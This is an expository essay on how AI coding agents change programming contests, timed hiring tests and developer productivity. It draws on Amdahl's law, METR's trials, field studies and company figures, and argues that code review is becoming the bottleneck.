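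Esolang's *Littleman* describes a language whose programs are drawings made of text characters. Each drawing contains rectangular rooms, and in each room a "little man" walks in a straight line, one character per tick, carrying out whatever instruction he steps on. Some instructions turn him. He can remember only three numbers, so any serious program needs several little men, who send each other numbers through pipes drawn between the rooms. Pipes can't cross. A day into the contest, the organisers added an instruction that splits one little man into two, and four new problems, which brought the number of problems to 16.

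For each problem, a team could earn up to one point for passing the tests and, if it passed them all, up to one more for how compact and fast its program was. For all but one problem, the organisers multiplied the area of the smallest square that holds the program by its running time, and ranked the programs by the result, lowest first. A program 30 characters wide and 12 high that runs for 200 ticks scores 900 × 200 = 180,000. One that fits into a 20-by-20 square and takes 300 ticks scores 400 × 300 = 120,000, so it ranks higher despite being slower.

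Agents may have had more trouble with this second point than with the strange language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on 80 easy problems in each of four obscure languages. In one of them, Befunge-98, which is also two-dimensional, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved four.

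The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated code in the obscure language instead of writing it directly. In Brainfuck, a language with only eight instructions, GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems this way and 29 when Sharma and colleagues made it write the Brainfuck itself. But the generated programs could be very long. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 failed with 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck it wrote directly, then passed with a generated program of 24,500 bytes. Under a scoring rule like littleman's, a program that long would pass the tests but rank near the bottom.

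In the contest, about 40 of some 268 teams solved all 16 problems. An entrant who reported using only Claude Fable, and who spent most of one contest day at a pool, came 23rd. The team in 24th place had written mostly by hand, and someone who used no AI finished around the middle. So an agent with little supervision could beat more than 90% of the field, but that wasn't enough to win. Among the teams that solved everything, the points for compactness and speed decided the order.

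Redesign can therefore preserve a contest, at least for a year. It took the organisers months, and they can't surprise anyone with littleman again.

### Timed tests in hiring

Employers have more at stake than contest organisers, because a timed test that applicants take at home decides whom they interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are strong. Working alone, 70% of the strong applicants pass the test and 5% of the others do. Now let some applicants from both groups submit a model's answer, which always passes:

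| Applicants who submit a model's answer | Number who pass | Of these, strong | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 140 | 78% |
| 4% | 213 | 142 | 67% |
| 20% | 344 | 152 | 44% |
| 50% | 590 | 170 | 29% |

The numbers are invented, apart from the 4%, which is the share of contestants that Codeforces seems to have removed from the upper part of one round. Even that rate makes the test noticeably less useful, because weak applicants far outnumber strong ones. If everyone used a model, everyone would pass, and only 20% of those who passed would be strong, the same share as among all applicants.

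Shortening the time limit makes the test worse at identifying strong applicants if enough applicants cheat by using a model. Suppose a shorter limit lets only 40% of the strong applicants and 1% of the others pass unaided. With no cheating, this makes the test more selective, and 91% of those who pass are strong. With 20% cheating, the share falls from 44% under the longer limit to 38% under the shorter one, because the shorter limit removes honest applicants but not cheaters. A model needs only a few minutes for most of these problems, so no time limit that a person could meet would prevent cheating.

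A supervised interview still works. The employer in the third row would have to hold 344 interviews to find 152 strong people, about 2.3 for each one, compared with 1.3 if nobody cheated. That is manageable, and a short supervised test before the full interview would remove most of the extra interviews.

#### Interviews that allow AI

The employer can instead let applicants use AI openly, but then a short programming problem is useless for ranking them. GPT-6 Astra gets full marks even on olympiad problems, so all applicants with access to a strong model would get about the same score. The task has to be large or vague enough that the applicant's own decisions affect the result, and everyone needs the same model, for the reason that worries AtCoder.

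OpenAI tried an extreme version with its Parameter Golf challenge, which ran for eight weeks, allowed agents, and was partly meant to find people to hire. In *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI writes that open-ended challenges can reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence". It also found that agents made it harder to review entries and assign credit, and it reproduced every record-breaking entry itself. This is a favourable account by the organiser, and it includes no comparison of how the people it found did in the job. An eight-week contest also suits applicants with a lot of free time.

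#### Whether a score predicts performance at work

A timed score is useful to an employer only if people with higher scores do the job better. Employers have trouble checking this even with their own records, because they see only the work of people they hired. If they hire only applicants who scored 90 or more, they can compare a 92 with a 97, but they never find out how somebody with a 60 would have done. Among people with nearly equal scores, luck and other qualities account for most of the differences in job performance, so a good test can look worthless.

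Employers could check the test fairly by giving it to applicants, hiring some of them without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores with their work a year later, but few would want to. Testing current employees is easier, though they have all passed some earlier filter and have less reason to try hard.

The link may also be modest, because the professional developers whom Xia and colleagues observed spent most of their time understanding existing code, which a timed test that starts from an empty file barely tests. If some of the people hired passed with a model's answer, their scores don't measure their own ability, which weakens the link further. A company that validated its home test in 2021 can't assume that the result still holds.

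### The case for testing people without AI

Someone who works with AI all day might still need unaided skill, because somebody has to notice when the model is wrong. GPT-5 solved noticeably more contest problems with an expert's explanation than without one, so a person who knew the method could still add a good deal. That gap has probably narrowed on short problems as models have improved. A person's knowledge matters more on work where no judge rejects a wrong program.

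The weak point in this argument is that writing a program quickly and spotting a fault in someone else's are different skills. It may be better to test fault-finding directly. An interviewer could show an applicant the bus program that considers only stretches beginning at the first stop, and ask for an input on which it fails. This takes a few minutes and almost no typing, and the applicant must understand both the problem and the program. A model could do it too, so the interviewer would have to be in the room or supply the computer.

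Learning is a second reason, and the one behind Wastl's comparison with the gym. Students who practise on short problems want to know what they can do alone, and a timed test is an easy way to find out. They have little reason to cheat, because only they will see the result.

Neither reason calls for a very short time limit, which partly measures how fast people type. An average typist needs about 16 minutes just to read a problem and type a 120-line solution, and a very fast one needs about 10. With a 30-minute limit, the fast typist has about 40% more time to think (20 minutes rather than 14), though typing speed hardly matters in a job where a model does the typing. With a one-hour limit, the difference falls to about 13%.

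## Working out what coding speed is worth in paid work

In a contest, the work ends when the judge accepts the program. Paid programmers also have to find out what a customer wants, fit new code into old code, get a colleague to approve it and repair it when it breaks. Faster coding leaves much of that work unchanged, so a whole project speeds up by less than the coding does.

### How much faster the whole project gets

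Let f be the share of a project's time that people spend writing code, and let s be how many times as fast the writing becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, everything else still takes 1 − f and the writing now takes f/s:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes 30% of a project's time (f = 0.3) and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its old time, so it goes 1.37 times as fast. If writing took no time at all, the project would go 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Going from a tenfold gain to an unlimited one saves only another 3% of the original project time.

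Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, where human thinking is the part extra agents can't shorten.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, works through the case of f = 0.2 and writing 20 times as fast, which gives an overall speedup of 1.235, against a maximum of 1.25. It also notes that real work doesn't run one step at a time. An engineer can sit in a meeting while an agent writes code, so even a slow agent takes up none of the engineer's working time. And if a team reviews code only on Thursdays, finishing it on Tuesday instead of Wednesday gains nothing.

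### How much of the week goes on writing code

In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about their previous five working days. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, roughly as much as meetings and other communication (12%). Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. Only 8% of the invited developers replied, and a security push at Microsoft during the survey may have reduced the time left for coding.

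An earlier Microsoft survey gives somewhat higher figures. The researcher Tom Zimmermann said on a Microsoft Research podcast in 2019 that developers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one, which is 20% and 14% of eight hours. Developers reported these times themselves in the study behind Meyer, Barr and colleagues' *Today was a Good Day*, which collected 5,971 responses. The software that Xia and colleagues installed on developers' computers recorded only 5% of their time as editing.

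| Measure of writing time | f | Writing 10 times as fast | Writing instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, logged by software | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Coding new features, 2024 survey | 11% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Writing code, bad day | 14% | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Writing code, good day | 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Illustration above | 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |

All these measurements predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, which is appropriate because f is the share before the speed-up. If only writing code gets faster, a typical developer finishes a week's work about 10 to 25% faster at most.

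But AI also speeds up other parts of the job. Using the shares from the 2024 survey, if writing becomes ten times as fast and debugging three times as fast, the week takes 0.80 + 0.011 + 0.03 = 0.841 of its old length, a speed-up of 1.19. If the extra code also doubles the time spent on review, from 5% to 10% of the old week, the total rises to 0.891 and the speed-up falls to 1.12, which removes more than a third of the gain.

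The value of s also varies by type of work. Andrew Ng writes in *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others* that agents speed up front-end work (the part of a website that users see) the most, followed by back-end work, infrastructure and research. He now expects front-end teams to deliver much faster than a year ago, but his expectations of research teams have changed far less.

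The formula also holds the amount of work fixed, but a developer might use the saved time to do more, as in Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* offers as the counterpoint. A developer who still spends 11% of the week writing code, at ten times the speed, produces 0.89 + 1.1 = 1.99 weeks' worth of work at the old prices. The same f and s therefore give a gain of 1.11 or 1.99, depending on whether the extra code is worth what it would once have cost. Usually it's worth less, because nobody was willing to pay the old price for it. Epoch AI similarly notes that developers might never have written some of the code from OpenAI's Codex by hand, so comparing the time taken with and without AI exaggerates the gain.

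### What the trials found

Peng and colleagues found the largest early gain on a task much like a short programming problem. Developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript, with automatic tests they could see, and those with GitHub Copilot took about 56% less time. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

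METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then ran a trial on real work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

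The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting for it took only 4%, so a faster model of the same quality would have saved them little time.

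#### METR's second attempt

Those models are now nearly two years old. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a larger experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

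METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him or her 20 hours alone.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The overall saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%.

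*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected a large gain, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. This fits METR's view that the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most.

People report much larger gains in surveys. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

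#### Two large field studies from 2026

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

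Output per developer had risen 2.09-fold by April 2026. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the rise reached all developers at once in early 2026, so the data can't show whether AI caused it.

The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI, and it grew with use. It was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's first trial, where the projects were about ten years old on average. The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request by the end.

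Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. Those who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than the study's model predicted they would have without the tools. These engineers already had AI assistance in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that. In weeks when engineers used the tools on five or more days, they merged 50% more than in weeks when they didn't use them, although they may have used the tools most when their work suited them. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

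These gains are larger than the formula seems to allow. With f = 0.11, even instant writing would give a speedup of only 1.12. Faster writing alone could produce a speedup of 1.46 only if writing had taken up at least 32% of the time before AI. Part of the gap arises because agents do more than write. Another part arises because pull requests leave out meetings, design and mentoring, so a developer who merges 46% more of them hasn't done 46% more of the whole job. Developers also took on different work. One Microsoft engineer split a huge test project into five files, a change they said they would never have attempted before.

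METR's trials timed fixed tasks, while the field studies counted output whose content could change. Together they suggest that by 2026 AI was raising typical developers' output by tens of percent, far less than it speeds up writing a short program.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

AI companies should be close to the best case, since they have the newest models and employees who know how to use them. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from single digits when Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that the share had reached 90% by the time of the company's stock market filing in October. According to Infobae's account of the same filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in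 the third quarter as in 2024.

These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the average engineer personally wrote 4.5 times as much as in 2024, which presumably didn't happen. Either Claude's share is closer to 98%, which "more than 90%" allows, or a line of code in 2026 doesn't represent the same amount of work as one in 2024.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. With f = 0.3 and code written eight times as fast, the formula gives only 1.36, presumably because it keeps the project the same size, whereas Anthropic's staff chose to produce far more code.

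The share of code a model writes is also weak evidence of who decides what to do. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), much less than Claude's share of the code.

Google's figures show a similar gap. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. But Google DeepMind said in October that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt.

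DeepMind's 88% figure shows how often people step in but not how long they take, so it isn't enough to work out how much faster the work has become. Suppose a change used to take an engineer an hour, and 12% of changes now need no help. If steering each of the others takes an hour, the average falls only to 53 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, the average falls to 13 minutes and the engineer gets through 4.5 times as many changes.

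### Where the limit moves

An agent running on GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second writes 162,000 tokens an hour. If nine in ten of those tokens go to reasoning, tests and commands, the remaining 16,200 make about 1,620 lines of code, at ten tokens a line.

A person can't check that much in an hour. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person could read 2,400 lines in an hour if code read like prose, but a reviewer has to work out how each line affects the rest of the program. Assuming a careful reviewer manages 300 lines an hour, checking one hour of the agent's work would take 5.4 hours.

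Developers spend about 6.4 hours a week on code review, according to earlier research cited in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a developer can review 1,920 lines in that time, which the agent writes in 71 minutes. On a service eight times as fast, the agent would write them in about nine minutes. Even if people review three times as fast as assumed, one person can't keep up with one agent that runs all day.

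Once review is the slowest step, writing code faster only lengthens the queue of changes waiting for review. If a team can review 100 changes a week and its agents produce 130, the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, 300 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait three weeks.

The company that He and colleagues studied had this problem. Pull requests increased 3.1-fold while reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half still received a human approval with no comment. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones, even though they needed no more rounds of revision.

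Quality didn't collapse, judging by the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, which stayed flat. But that share only includes faults that somebody notices and reverses. *Vibe Coding* reports worse results from a panel of 22,000 developers. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, had found by May 2026 that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. Faros benefits commercially when companies worry about these problems, and the teams using its software may not be typical, but incidents are a better measure of harm than reversals.

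### Four ways to reduce the review load

#### Smaller changes

A reviewer can keep a 50-line change in mind more easily than a 1,000-line one. But the median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61, so a team probably has to enforce small changes.

Dividing 1,200 lines into 20 changes adds 100 minutes to four hours of reading if a reviewer needs five minutes to get back into the context each time. Reviewers could also miss a flaw in the overall design because each change looks fine and nobody looked at all 20 together.

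#### Tests

Tests check a program without anyone reading it, and agents write them quickly. But as with the brute-force checker for the bus problem, an agent that misunderstood the task will write tests that contain the same mistake, so a person has to supply some of the expected results. Supplying them is much less work than reading the program, although tests cover only the cases that someone thought of.

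#### Review by models

A model can review every change within minutes, but it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code, as the overlapping failures in the BOBA tests suggest.

More code can mean more faults even when review improves. Suppose 100 changes in a period contain a fault and human reviewers catch 60, so 40 reach customers. If the volume of changes rises 3.1 times with the same fault rate, 310 changes contain a fault. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of them lets 62 through, 55% more than before.

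#### Machine-checked proofs

If code comes with a proof, a program called a proof checker confirms that the code meets a precise specification on every possible input. A person then only has to read the specification, which can be much shorter than the code. For the bus problem, it might be "the output is the length of the longest run of consecutive stops whose changes add up to zero, or 0 if there is none".

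The proof only shows that the program meets the specification in that sentence. If the author writes "the longest run starting at the first stop", the checker will accept a proof for a program that gives wrong answers. It will also accept the slow program that tries every stretch if the specification doesn't mention running time. Many requirements in paid work, such as a page being easy to use, have no precise specification to prove.

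All four methods save reviewers from reading code, but they still need a person who knows what the code is supposed to do.

### Which human speeds still count

Typing speed and quick recall of syntax have lost most of their value in paid work. According to *Vibe Coding*, agents write all the code in over 1,300 of the pull requests that the payments company Stripe merges each week, so typing speed doesn't affect how soon those are ready. Typing took up little of the working week even before AI, so the change matters less to professionals than to contestants on easy problems.

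The skills that should become more valuable are describing a task precisely, reading code, and noticing early that the agent is going the wrong way. Noticing early saves the most time. If an agent misreads a request in its first minute, someone who spots the mistake after five minutes loses five minutes, while someone who finds it only in the finished work loses the whole run and the time spent checking it.

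Developers tend to agree. One respondent to Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey said the tools suit senior developers, who can split work into pieces and then judge the results for "correctness, completeness, and sanity". The same person doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", would use them as effectively.

The measured gains don't follow that pattern neatly. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in the experiments with 4,867 developers, the gains went mainly to juniors, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains among junior engineers and senior managers than among people in the middle. At He and colleagues' company, the gain was 27% for ordinary engineers and about 40% for the more senior grades, but the differences could be due to chance.

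Managers there gained the most, at 86%. Managers spend their days describing and judging work, so we would expect this if those skills had become more valuable. However, they had written little code before, and going from two pull requests a month to nearly four is the same percentage gain as going from 20 to 37.

Demand for careful reading rose at that company, though each change got much less of it. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by nearly half, to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the total number with comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

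Evidence from hiring is thinner. Shopify requires teams to show why AI can't do a job before they ask for more staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Both policies favor people who can direct a model, but have little to do with how fast someone codes alone, which is what timed interviews measure. They also show that some employers hope to hire fewer people, so a skill can become more important to the work without being better paid. None of the trials and field studies above measured pay, so they don't show whether employers pay more for good reviewers.

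He and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the ability to check AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that long reliance on AI can erode it. If that is right, companies that rely on AI are weakening a skill they need more of. Junior developers used to learn to read code partly by writing it, so a company whose agents write nearly all its code will have to teach them to read it some other way.

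### When a person is still faster

Some edits are too small to be worth delegating to an AI agent. For example, a developer with a file open might take about ten seconds to change a waiting time from 30 seconds to 60 by hand. Delegating the change would take about 39 seconds: 17 to type a 15-word request at 52 words a minute, perhaps 12 for the agent to find and change the line, and another ten to check the result. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, IBM engineer Chris Hay told Davison that for certain tasks it may be quicker "just to do it yourself rather than convincing the AI", though he added that this didn't make AI useless.

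A developer who makes 20 such edits a day by hand saves about ten minutes, or 2% of the working day.

Knowing a large codebase is a bigger advantage. A model reads a page far faster than any person, but the projects in METR's first trial averaged 1.1 million lines, or roughly 11 million tokens. That is 12 times the longest prompt in Epoch AI's timing tests, so an agent has to search for the parts that matter, while a developer with five years on the project may go straight to the right file. AI slowed the developers in that trial most on the tasks they knew best. Agents have become much better at searching since then, but the small gain in older repositories at He and colleagues' company suggests that knowing the codebase still helped developers in April 2026.

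Fast coding can also be worth more than the formula gives, because it can shorten the rest of the project. The formula assumes that non-coding time stays the same, but some of that time is spent building the wrong thing and finding out late. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post otherwise sceptical about the gains, reports that a first draft with an unfamiliar library now takes minutes instead of hours.

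Suppose a ten-week project has three weeks of coding, two weeks of rework after the customer sees the first version and asks for changes, and five weeks of everything else. Coding ten times as fast shortens the project to 7.3 weeks, the same speed-up of 1.37 as before. If the team also shows the customer a rough version in the first few days and avoids the rework, the project takes 5.3 weeks, a speed-up of 1.89. The rough version helps only if somebody looks at it carefully and changes the plan, so most of the extra gain depends on how quickly people can tell that a version is wrong.
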